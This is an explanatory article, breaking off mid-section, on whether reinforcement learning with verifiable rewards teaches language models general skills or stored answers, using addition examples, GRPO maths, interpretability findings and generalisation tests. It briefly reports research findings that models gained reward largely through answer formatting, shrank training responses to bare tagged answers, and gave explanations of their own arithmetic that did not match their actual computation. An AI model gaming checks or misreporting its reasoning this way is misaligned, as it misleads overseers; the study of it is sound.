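# Whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model general skills or particular answers

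## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models now routinely use it as a late stage of training, especially for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Scores on the trained tasks usually go up, but it is much less clear what the model has learned when they do.

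Suppose a model receives the prompt "23 + 45 =" and responds "23 + 45 = 68". A checker compares 68 with the correct sum and returns a reward of 1, and training then makes similar responses more likely. The reward alone doesn't show what the model learned. Training may have strengthened a stored answer, a link between this question and 68 that doesn't help with 24 + 45. It may have strengthened a general ability to add, which would also help with 58 + 17. Or it may have strengthened only the form of the response, the habit of putting the final number where the checker searches for it.

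The form of an answer can change scores a good deal. A checker is often a short program that extracts the text between two tags, so a model that works out the correct answer, 68, but leaves it in the middle of a sentence scores zero. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, graded every response on whether it was correct and properly tagged (the strict score), whether it was correct regardless of tags (the lenient score), and whether the tags were there at all. A short training run on mathematics problems raised the strict score far more than the lenient one, so much of the apparent progress was in presentation. With longer training, the answers themselves also improved modestly. One run can evidently have more than one of these effects, in proportions that shift as training continues.

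### From pretraining to reward

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the response is complete. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses, called its policy in reinforcement learning. For "23 + 45 =", a weak model's policy might put most of its probability on responses that end in 68 and spread the rest over those that end in 67, 78 and 58.

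Post-training covers whatever developers do to the model after pretraining. Here, "base model" means the model as it stands before the stage under study, which may already have had a good deal of post-training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026), for instance, starts its reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers collect prompts and complete responses written by people or by another model. They then adjust the weights to raise the probability of each token in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. They do this by minimising the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to the response tokens. Every token contributes to this sum, which falls only as the model becomes more likely to reproduce the responses. For example, training on the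 response "23 + 45 = 68" makes that exact text more likely, including its spacing.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example responses. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes the usual loop. The model produces several complete responses, called rollouts, to one question. A checker gives each correct rollout a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. The update makes the correct rollouts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and the loop moves on to another question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, sampled eight rollouts per question. Suppose that six of the eight end in the correct answer, 68, and two end in 78. Most of these researchers use a version of the method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each rollout's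 reward with the group's average, here 0.75. The difference, after scaling, is the rollout's advantage, which is positive for the six correct rollouts and negative for the two incorrect ones.

If all eight rollouts were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Pang and Wang's training procedure discards such groups of rollouts. A strong current model would therefore learn almost nothing from "23 + 45", which stands in here for problems that a model gets right some of the time.

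The word "verifiable" distinguishes this method from older practice, in which human raters, or a second model trained on their ratings, scored the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, reports that checkers are less noisy than raters, but that a positive reward may be rare on hard problems and usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. For the sum, a reward of 1 means only that the final number is 68, which could be the result of sound working or a lucky guess. Some trainers add a separate reward for format, deliberately training the form of the answer as well as its correctness.

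SFT trains the model to imitate responses that somebody else supplied, while RLVR makes the model's own responses more or less likely. Developers often use both. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran SFT first because it stabilized the output format enough for reinforcement learning to make progress. Hou and colleagues dispute the title's claim about what each method teaches, because in their experiments much of the difference between the methods disappeared once SFT had as many rollouts to train on as reinforcement learning did.

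### Memorisation, general skill and the ground between them

Memorisation means producing the right answer because the question and answer, or a near copy, appeared in training. Chu and colleagues define it somewhat more narrowly, as the capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples when prompted. A general skill is a computation that gives right answers on inputs that never appeared in training.

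Addition illustrates the difference between a general skill and memorised answers. A table with 10,000 entries could give the sum of every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, but it would not include 123 + 45. Extending it to numbers up to 999 would take a million entries. The column method that children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Those hundred sums are memorised, so a general skill can have memorised parts.

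Which of these a given model relies on is partly a question about its internal workings. The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers, each of which modifies them. The values at any point in this process are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions. In "23 + 45 =", for example, they can move what the model has computed about 23 and 45 to the position of the equals sign, where it must produce the answer. Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time, using many simple units called neurons.

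A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading explanation, that models must represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that stand for something recognisable, such as "this number ends in 6". A circuit is a set of connected components (attention heads, MLPs, or the neurons and features within them) that together carry out a computation.

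Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the circuits for arithmetic in four pretrained models and found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules, rather than a table of answers or anything like the column method. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even or falls within certain bounds. No single rule is enough to solve 226 − 68, but together they usually give 158 the highest score. When the model gets a problem wrong, the most likely reason is that the rules didn't raise the correct answer's score enough.

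A model of this sort can answer sums that were not in its training data, which a lookup table cannot do, but it still fails on some sums that the column method would get right. Memorisation and general skill are therefore better treated as two ends of a range, and it is useful to ask for which inputs a model's computation gives correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues caution that the models they studied represent each number up to some limit as a single token, and that a model that receives numbers digit by digit might well do something closer to the column method.

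A model can also apply one particular memorised fact in many contexts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model relies partly on a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The feature that carries this fact is also active when the model predicts the next time in a column of astronomical measurements, and when it predicts the year in a journal citation from the volume number. Finding a memorised fact inside a model therefore does not show that the model only memorises.

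### Recognising addition and performing it

To use the remembered fact about 6 and 9 in a journal citation, the model must first represent that the citation calls for addition. Here, a concept is a representation, such as a pattern in the activations that is present when the task is addition, whether the prompt reads "23 + 45", "twenty-three plus forty-five" or "Ana had 23 stamps and bought 45 more". A skill is a computation, such as the one that takes 23 and 45 and yields 68.

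There is evidence that models handle the two at different stages. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* looked at models that had to answer word problems without writing out any working.

In that 2025 study, information about which operation the problem needed reached the final token position first. The numbers arrived a layer or two later, and the MLPs then computed the result. Copying activations from one run into another at each of these stages changed the output as expected from this order.

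Suppose a model adds reliably but often treats "bought 45 more" as a cue to multiply. Rewarding correct final answers to word problems may make it better at recognizing when to add without making it better at adding. Its score would rise with either improvement.

A model's explanation of addition is a poor guide to whether it can add and to how it does so. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explain a procedure flawlessly but cannot carry it out reliably. Even when a model's answer is right, its explanation may not match the method it used. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95 for 36 + 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The features they traced showed that it had estimated the total roughly and, in parallel, computed the last digit separately, with no carrying.

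### What depends on the answer

Developers train a model on a finite set of tasks, and users bring it tasks from outside that set. If training has strengthened the model's recall of stored answers, a high score on familiar questions is weak evidence that it can answer unfamiliar ones. If training has strengthened the form of its answers, they may be easier to grade even though the model is no more capable than before. A general skill would carry over to new tasks, though perhaps only to some of them.

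Pang and Wang describe a skill that generalised only partly. They trained a model on puzzles that give it a function's code and an output string and ask for several inputs that produce that output. On puzzles like those in training, the model mostly used a sound method, working backwards from the output step by step, even for functions it had never seen. On harder variants, such as ones where the input and output differ in length, it largely abandoned that method and guessed whole strings one after another, often until it ran out of space. It had neither memorised the answers nor found a way to cheat the checker, and its training score would not have revealed the problem. Adding puzzles with exactly one solution to the training restored much of the step-by-step method on the harder variants, so the choice of training tasks affected how widely the model applied the skill.

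Researchers disagree about what RLVR contributes, and a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate fundamental and unresolved. Some hold that training makes the model more likely to give correct responses that the base model could already produce. Others hold that training can teach the model to solve problems the base model could not.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "new". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, such as adding two five-digit numbers by columns. If a model completes each step independently with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts. If that probability rises to 0.7, it solves the problem about once in six. The base model could already do each step some of the time, so it is fair to call the change amplification.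 Wang and colleagues call it a new capability, because they count a problem as beyond a model if it gets no correct answer in a large number of attempts, 128 in their case.

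## What a reward signal can and cannot single out

Whether one calls the result amplification or a new capability, it comes from a single update rule, and that rule limits what a reward can teach. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives y when prompted with x, and A(x,y) for the advantage. Training moves the weights in the direction

E[ A(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

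which is known as the policy gradient. The term ∇log π(y|x) is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the log probability of y rises as that weight increases. E stands for an average over training prompts and over responses that the model itself samples. Each rollout therefore contributes one push, towards the response if its advantage is positive and away from it if negative.

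In GRPO, as Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write it out, the advantage of a rollout with reward r is

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the earlier example, where six of eight rollouts ended in 68 and the average reward was 0.75, σ is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If only one of the eight had ended in 68, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success gets a much harder push than a common one.

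When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, the reward contributes nothing to the update, although a penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one Hou and colleagues use, can still change the weights. This limits learning on hard problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will have no successes in about 92% of its groups of eight. If the reward is random, its updates cancel out on average, so the gains that some teams have reported from random rewards need another explanation.

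*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for a single problem, dividing by σ changes only the size of the expected update. Across several problems, it changes the weight of each one, so the combined update may no longer follow the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and GRPO multiplies all of them by the same advantage. When the task is addition, the digits of the answer, the working before it, the spacing and the tags all get equal credit, and the formula has no term specific to addition.

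### How a reward for one sum affects another

Suppose the trainer makes one update on one rollout y to prompt x. The new weights are the old ones plus η A(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Now take a different prompt x′, say "58 + 17 =", and its correct answer y′. For a small step, the change in log π(y′|x′) is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the step just taken (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Substituting the step gives

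Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A(x,y) · ⟨∇log π(y|x), ∇log π(y′|x′)⟩

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) states this as a proposition, with an error of order η². Rewarding 68 for the first sum makes 75 more likely for the second if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposing directions.

In a lookup table with separate parameters for every prompt, rewarding an answer to "23 + 45 =" has no effect on "58 + 17 =". The gradients for the two prompts are nonzero on different parameters, so their inner product is zero. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding one answer generally affects how it responds to other prompts too.

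Rewarding a correct answer to one sum can affect the model's answers to other sums without improving its addition. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the influence of one example on another into two parts, one of which depends only on how similar the model's final internal representations of the two contexts are. Even unrelated samples have rather similar representations, with an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari proves that if these similarities are never negative, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token in every context. Through this part, a reward for "68" after "23 + 45 =" therefore tends to raise "68" after "58 + 17 =", where it is wrong. Any sensitivity to the difference between the two sums has to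 come from the other part, which depends on how the representations respond to changes in the weights.

The spread can also make a model worse at some problems. Nguyen and colleagues collected correct responses that their base models had written to training problems, and tracked the probability of those responses during RLVR on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on the first attempt rose across four test benchmarks, but the probability of the old correct responses fell. That fall might be harmless if the models had only replaced one correct solution with another, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts also fell, dropping below the base model's after about 300 steps. The models could therefore no longer solve some problems they had been able to solve before.

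Average overlaps can hide much of this. Yu and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, and found that the net overlap between prompts was close to zero because sizeable positive and negative overlaps nearly cancelled. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed almost perpendicular throughout a run in which mathematics performance later dropped. Overlaps can also change during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that they stayed fairly stable in a network trained on handwritten digits, but Nguyen and colleagues found that each RLVR update affected other problems more strongly as training went on.

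### A toy adder with stored answers

This toy example does not describe any real network. Suppose a model's score, or logit, for the correct answer to training prompt i is b + a_i, where b is the strength of a working adder that all prompts share and a_i is the strength of a stored answer to prompt i alone. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(b + a_i)), so the model is right half the time when b and a_i are both zero.

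Raising b improves all N training prompts, while raising a_i improves only prompt i. If training treats the prompts equally, b grows N times as fast as each a_i and stays N times as large. A trained prompt gains b + a_i and an unseen sum gains only b, so N/(N + 1) of the gain carries over to unseen sums. This fraction is 1/2 with one training prompt and 10/11 with ten. If training stops when the model gets its training prompts right 90% of the time, its accuracy on unseen sums will be 75% with one training prompt and about 88% with ten.

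These figures assume that the adder already exists, works on every sum, and can be adjusted by training as easily as the stored answers. Suppose the last assumption fails, and a change in b moves the scores only a tenth as much as an equal change in a_i. Then b grows more slowly, and each unit of b also raises the scores less. With ten training prompts, only 1/11 of the gain carries over, and it takes 100 prompts to bring that share back to a half.

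More prompts don't always help, either. Suppose a third number, f, represents the habit of putting the answer in tags, and this habit also helps on every prompt. Then b and f grow at the same rate however many sums the trainer supplies. More sums in the same layout make the stored answers relatively less important but don't change the balance between adding and formatting.

### Equal rewards for different computations

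A reward depends on the prompt and the response, and an outcome checker uses only the final answer. Two models that give the same responses to the training prompts therefore earn the same reward, whatever happens inside them. Suppose that none of the training sums involves a carry. A model that adds each column and drops any carry will get every training sum right, such as 23 + 45, and so will a table of stored answers. Both will earn as much reward in training as a model that can add correctly. But the model that drops carries will answer 65 to 58 + 17, instead of 75.

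Several computations fit the reward equally well in this case, so something else must determine which one the model learns. In the toy case, the main candidates are how strong each computation is at the start, how easily training can change it, and how varied the prompts are. Even one training sum with a carry would reduce the faulty adder's reward. Variety in the solutions can also matter. Hou and colleagues prove, for shallow transformers, that SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning once its examples cover enough solution methods.

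Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which the starting point visibly decides the outcome. A conditional policy, in their usage, is a way of responding that differs between kinds of prompt. Their idealised model is a weighted mixture of several,

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x)

which amounts to picking component i with probability w_i and then responding as that component would. Training leaves the components alone and changes only the weights, through one adjustable score per component. (A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.) If component i earns an average reward r_i on the training prompts and the whole mixture earns R, the score of component i changes at the rate w_i(r_i − R).

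Their Proposition 2.1 applies when the components don't all earn the same reward. Every component that earns less than the best one eventually loses all its weight, which they call concentration. Among components that tie for best, any that starts with more weight than another pulls further ahead of it, which they call amplification. The proof of amplification uses v = e^−score, which is smaller for a heavier component. The v of every tied component falls by the same amount, and the ratio of two weights is the inverse ratio of their v's. If two tied components start with v's of 1 and 2, the first has twice the weight of the second. After both v's fall by 0.5, to 0.5 and 1.5, the first has three times the weight, although the two have earned identical rewards. The calculation does not involve behaviour on prompts outside the training set.

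The researchers then approximated such mixtures in real models. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question preceded by the label A or B. A component named Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, a component named Bob does the reverse, and each begins its response with its name. After SFT on 1,500 such transcripts, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. Reinforcement learning then used only label-A prompts and rewarded the correct answer, regardless of the name. The model came to respond as Alice, and its accuracy under label B fell to zero on the same questions it could answer under label A. When trained on label-B prompts instead, it came to respond as Bob and failed under label A.

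| Starting model and kinds of prompt | Accuracy on rewarded prompts | Accuracy on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, labels A and B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, labels A and B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, two different question sets, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, components that reason in English or Chinese | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The original Gemma 3 1B had scored 65%, so the gain to 63% mostly restored an ability the model had before the experiment. In the last variation, the reward again covered only the final answer. The share of Chinese reasoning on the unrewarded prompts still rose from 40% to 95%, because the component that answered the rewarded prompts happened to reason in Chinese.

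In a version with a mixture of twenty components, each component answered under three of six labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one component that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero. Broader training data did not produce a model that answered under all six labels, because no component in the mixture did.

The closest match to a tie comes from an experiment whose SFT data mixed three components in the proportions 80, 15 and 5. They answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Reinforcement learning on questions dated 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 components equally, because both answer those questions. The 2025 component, which had the larger starting share of the two, ended with 81% of responses. A second round, on questions dated 2026, moved 96% of responses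 to the 2026 component. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 remained zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues offer these results as existence proofs. The models are mostly small, the labels are artificial, and the team found it hard to combine the more natural variations in one experiment. Most importantly, they deliberately left out any component that answers under every label. Such a component would have tied with Alice on the label-A prompts, and what happened to it would have depended on its starting weight. Ordinary pretraining may well leave general ways of answering much stronger than oddly restricted ones. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

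### Rewarding the steps

A checker can score the working as well as the answer. An outcome reward gives positive credit to every line of a response that ends in 68, even a faulty line such as "3 + 5 = 9". A step reward can make that line less likely and the other lines more likely. It can also help where an outcome reward gives no signal. If all eight rollouts miss 68 but three of them get the last digit right, their step scores differ, so training can still favor the better rollouts.

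In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of reward on a task that is hard to do in one step. The model receives a list of values, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. A short response states only the product, and a long one writes out the running product after each value. They pretrained transformers on lists of 50 values, with long responses in a quarter of the data. The models learned to do the long computation correctly but could only guess in short responses. Since short responses were more common, a model that always chose its most probable token gave short responses and was right about half the time. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% within a small number of updates, and the responses grew to full length.

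In most of the set-ups Tsilivis and colleagues tested, an outcome reward was enough to pick out the general computation, because the model could already produce it and it scored better than the alternative. A long response is almost always right and a short one is right half the time, so keeping only the correct responses roughly doubles the odds of a long one. Starting from odds of 1 to 3, three rounds bring them to about 8 to 3. The number of rounds needed therefore grows logarithmically as long responses become rarer at the start. Their theorem gives the same kind of growth, though it covers a simplified linear model and a reward that checks the whole sequence. There are about 10^15 possible lists of 50 values, so the model could hardly succeed by storing answers.

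When reinforcement learning began too early in pretraining, responses sometimes grew longer without becoming reliably correct, presumably because the reward had made long responses more common before the model could do the computation in them correctly. The reward for the whole sequence penalised faulty working but accepted a correct answer with no working.

Step rewards narrow down how a model could be reaching its answers, particularly when it writes its working before the answer and can use it. But they still score only text, so "3 + 5 = 8" earns the same credit whether the model produced it from a memorised fact or from several partial rules that happen to favour 8. Correct steps also don't show how the model represents the task. One model may write them because it represents the problem as addition, and another because it has learned what to do when two numbers appear on either side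 of a plus sign. The second model would fail on a word problem in which Ana has 23 stamps and buys 45 more. Trainers can add such problems so that the two models earn different rewards, or they can try to reward something measured inside the model, as some concept-based training methods do.

### Staying close to the starting model

If the starting model determines much of what the reward leaves open, how far training moves the model from that starting point matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model. The paper measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

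One simple way to improve a model is to take its responses to a prompt, throw out the wrong ones and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The new distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution that contains only correct responses. Suppose a model answers "23 + 45 =" correctly with written working 60% of the time, correctly without working 15% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Throwing out the wrong answers raises the first two shares to 80% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at four to one. A theorem extends this result to policy-gradient training, which should converge to the closest policy that always earns the reward. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, a reward of 0 or 1, and a convex family of policies, meaning that any blend of two policies in the family also belongs to it. Transformers don't satisfy the last condition in general.

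The amplification result of Barzdukas and colleagues suggests that actual training may exaggerate the starting model's preferences among correct responses, not just preserve them. The four-to-one ratio would grow under ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores. It stays fixed under the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to its effect on the probabilities.

The experimental evidence concerns forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability than models trained by SFT. The KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task's prompts, accounted for about 71% of the variation in this loss. To find the cause, the researchers compared four training methods.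 One that sampled from the current model but ignored wrong responses behaved much like GRPO, while one that used both right and wrong responses from outside sources behaved much like SFT. The difference therefore came from on-policy training, in which the responses are sampled from the current model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that SFT can also cause much less forgetting if its examples come from a recent version of the model, for instance if they are regenerated every epoch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the two accounts as complementary.

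None of this measures memorisation, and the toy case suggests why closeness to the base model is a poor guide to it. A model with b = 2 and no stored answers responds to the training prompts exactly as one with b = 0 and every a_i equal to 2 does, so both are equally far from the base model on those prompts. Over all possible sums, the model with stored answers is closer to the base model, because its responses to unseen sums haven't changed.

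On-policy training makes one kind of memorisation harder. SFT can teach a model an answer it would never have produced, by including that answer in the examples. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only after the model samples it. But an answer the model partly memorised in pretraining will appear in the rollouts and earn the same reward as one the model worked out.

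## How generalisation is tested

A model earns the same reward on a training question whether it recalls a stored answer or works the answer out. To tell which it is doing, researchers give it questions that differ from the training questions in a known way. Suppose a trainer rewards a model for correct sums of two-digit numbers, always in the layout "23 + 45 =". The table lists tests of what the model has learned. Each test should also be run on the base model, since only the change in score can be due to the training.

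| Test | Example | A pass rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs | 58 + 17 | Stored answers to the rewarded questions alone | Answers stored in pretraining |
| New wording | "Find the total of 58 and 17" | A response tied to the training layout | Rules that fail on some kinds of sum |
| Held-out carry pattern | 47 + 58, after training without such carries | A method that drops those carries | A method limited to two digits |
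| Longer numbers | 4,729 + 3,586 | A table of two-digit sums | Partial rules that cover most digit patterns |
| Changed rule | 23 + 45 in base 8, which is 70 | Automatic decimal answers | Conversion to decimal and back |
| Word problem | Ana has 23 stamps and buys 45 more | Dependence on the plus sign | A habit of adding any two numbers in a story |
| Combined operations | (23 + 45) × 2 | Addition that works only as the last step | Methods that fail in longer chains |
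| Unrelated tasks | Translate a sentence | Large losses on those tasks | Losses on tasks outside the test |

### Choosing which sums to hold back

The 90 two-digit numbers make 8,100 ordered pairs, or 4,095 pairs if order doesn't matter. The trainer should divide the 4,095 unordered pairs between training and test, so that both orders of a pair stay on the same side of the split. If a random 80% of the ordered pairs went into training instead, then for a test question such as 23 + 45 there would be an 80% chance that 45 + 23 was a training question.

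A model may also treat the two orders of the operands differently. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a small model that learned all 3,000 of its training examples perfectly but did poorly when a test swapped the operands. It needed between 10,000 and 20,000 training examples to get over 99% of the swapped cases right. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites similar failures in large models that are otherwise good at addition. Reversed training pairs are therefore worth testing as a separate set.

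A sum held back from reinforcement learning may still have appeared in the pretraining text. Most two-digit sums probably did, but a random pair of twelve-digit numbers almost certainly did not, because there are about 8 × 10^23 such pairs. Researchers can look for leaks of published benchmarks by giving the model the start of a question and checking whether it can complete the rest.

A model can also behave differently on its training prompts than on new ones. In one long run by Du and colleagues, responses to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than a tagged answer, while the reward stayed high. The same model still wrote solutions of normal length on held-out problems.

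### Carries and longer numbers

A random sample of unseen pairs contains few of the hardest cases. In two-digit addition, the rarest carry pattern is a cascade, in which a carry from the ones column raises the tens total from 9 to 10, as in 47 + 58 = 105. Only 360 of the 8,100 ordered pairs have one. A model that got all of these wrong and every other pair right would average 95.6% on such samples.

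Real models have a weakness of this kind. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, write a number one digit at a time from the left, so they must choose the first digit before writing the digits that determine the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models look ahead by only one column. That is enough for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 = 13 guarantees a carry into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, the tens digits total 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the ones column, and a model that looks only one column ahead has to guess.

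The test used five sets of 100 sums, each with a different carry pattern. The models did well on the three sets where the tens digits alone determine whether to carry into the hundreds, but struggled with the first digit on the two where the tens digits total 9. One of those two sets contains cascades, such as 246 + 155, where a carry from the units causes another from the tens. The other contains sums with no carries, such as 256 + 142. This control is needed because a model that always carried when the tens digits total 9 would get every cascade right.

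Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the two models' scores of 94.6% to 98.0%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 digit pairs total 9, so on random numbers the rule would be right only about 95% of the time. Most of the models' scores are higher, which suggests the models do somewhat better than guessing on the hard sums. The carry-pattern sets are stronger evidence for the rule than the match in overall accuracy.

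Adding more numbers at once makes the problem worse. With four numbers, the carry is uncertain for 9 of the 37 possible column totals. Accuracy fell steeply as the count increased from two numbers to eleven.

A failure on longer problems doesn't always mean that the model lacks the skill. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined wrong answers to matrix problems of increasing size from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. As the problems grew, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of the model's working to below 40%, and guesses about the answer took up a larger share. These percentages are approximate because another language model labelled the steps. The calculations DeepSeek-R1 did carry out were more often correct on the larger problems. A test with longer numbers should therefore record the working as well as the answer.

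### New symbols and changed rules

In base 8, 23 + 45 is 70, because 3 + 5 makes one eight with nothing left over. A model that answers 68 is still adding in decimal. Chu and colleagues similarly change the rules of a card game by altering the values of the face cards.

A tester can also keep the rule and change the symbols. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave models a dictionary that replaced the digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with new symbols, and a sum written in them. In one version, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. Each model attempted the same five sums at every level of difficulty, ten times each. The table shows how often the models gave the correct sum.

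| What the symbols spell out | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unconnected words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o always recognised that it had a calculation to do, but it still got the last kind of problem wrong in 60% of attempts. The sums were no harder than before, so the misleading words must have interfered with either the translation into digits or the addition. Asking the model to write out the translated sum before solving it would show which step was affected.

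Scores from fifty attempts at five sums are much weaker evidence than scores from fifty different sums, since one awkward sentence can affect a fifth of the score. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also have identical scores at four of the five levels, which would be a surprising coincidence and may be an error. The two OpenAI models date from late 2024, and even then o1 was almost unaffected. The test doesn't support De Leeuw and colleagues' broad conclusion that language models have no genuine capacity to reason, because one of the four models scored at least 94% throughout.

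### Word problems and varied templates

A word problem tests both whether the model recognises that it should add and whether it can add. The tester can separate the two by also giving the model the bare sum, 23 + 45. If the model gets that right but the stamp problem wrong, it probably has trouble reading the problem. The set should also include stories that call for subtraction, such as one in which Ana gives 23 stamps away, because otherwise a model that adds any two numbers it finds will pass.

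Another drawback of published word problems is that a model may have seen them, so several teams generate new versions from templates. The best-known set is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *LPDS* (2026), it has 100 templates, each made from a different problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Each template keeps the solution steps fixed and lets the names, numbers and other details vary. A model that has learned the method should do about as well on the new versions as on the original if the new numbers are no harder to work with.

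*MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that a range of then-recent models all lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. One possible reason is that they had memorised the original problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites experiments in which models made both arithmetic errors and invalid reasoning steps when the numbers in a problem were changed.

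*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares ways of solving GSM-Symbolic problems and provides evidence that arithmetic is only part of the difficulty. In one method, called PAL, the model writes a short program and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic. PAL was the least robust to the changes in the problems, even though the interpreter doesn't make mistakes in addition. This is probably because the interpreter computes a wrong answer when the model writes the wrong program, whereas a model working in ordinary language may still recover from a mistake.

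Newer tests vary more than names and numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates versions of a problem that differ in meaning from the original, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) corrupts how a problem is presented without rewriting the problem. Sun and colleagues point out that when a test varies only the numbers, the same solution usually still works. Passing such a test shows that the model can apply a method to new values, but not that it can adapt the method or find another.

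### Three kinds of distance from the training problems

Sun and colleagues built OMEGA, a benchmark with 40 problem generators in six areas of mathematics. It has matched training and test sets for each of three kinds of generalisation adapted from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

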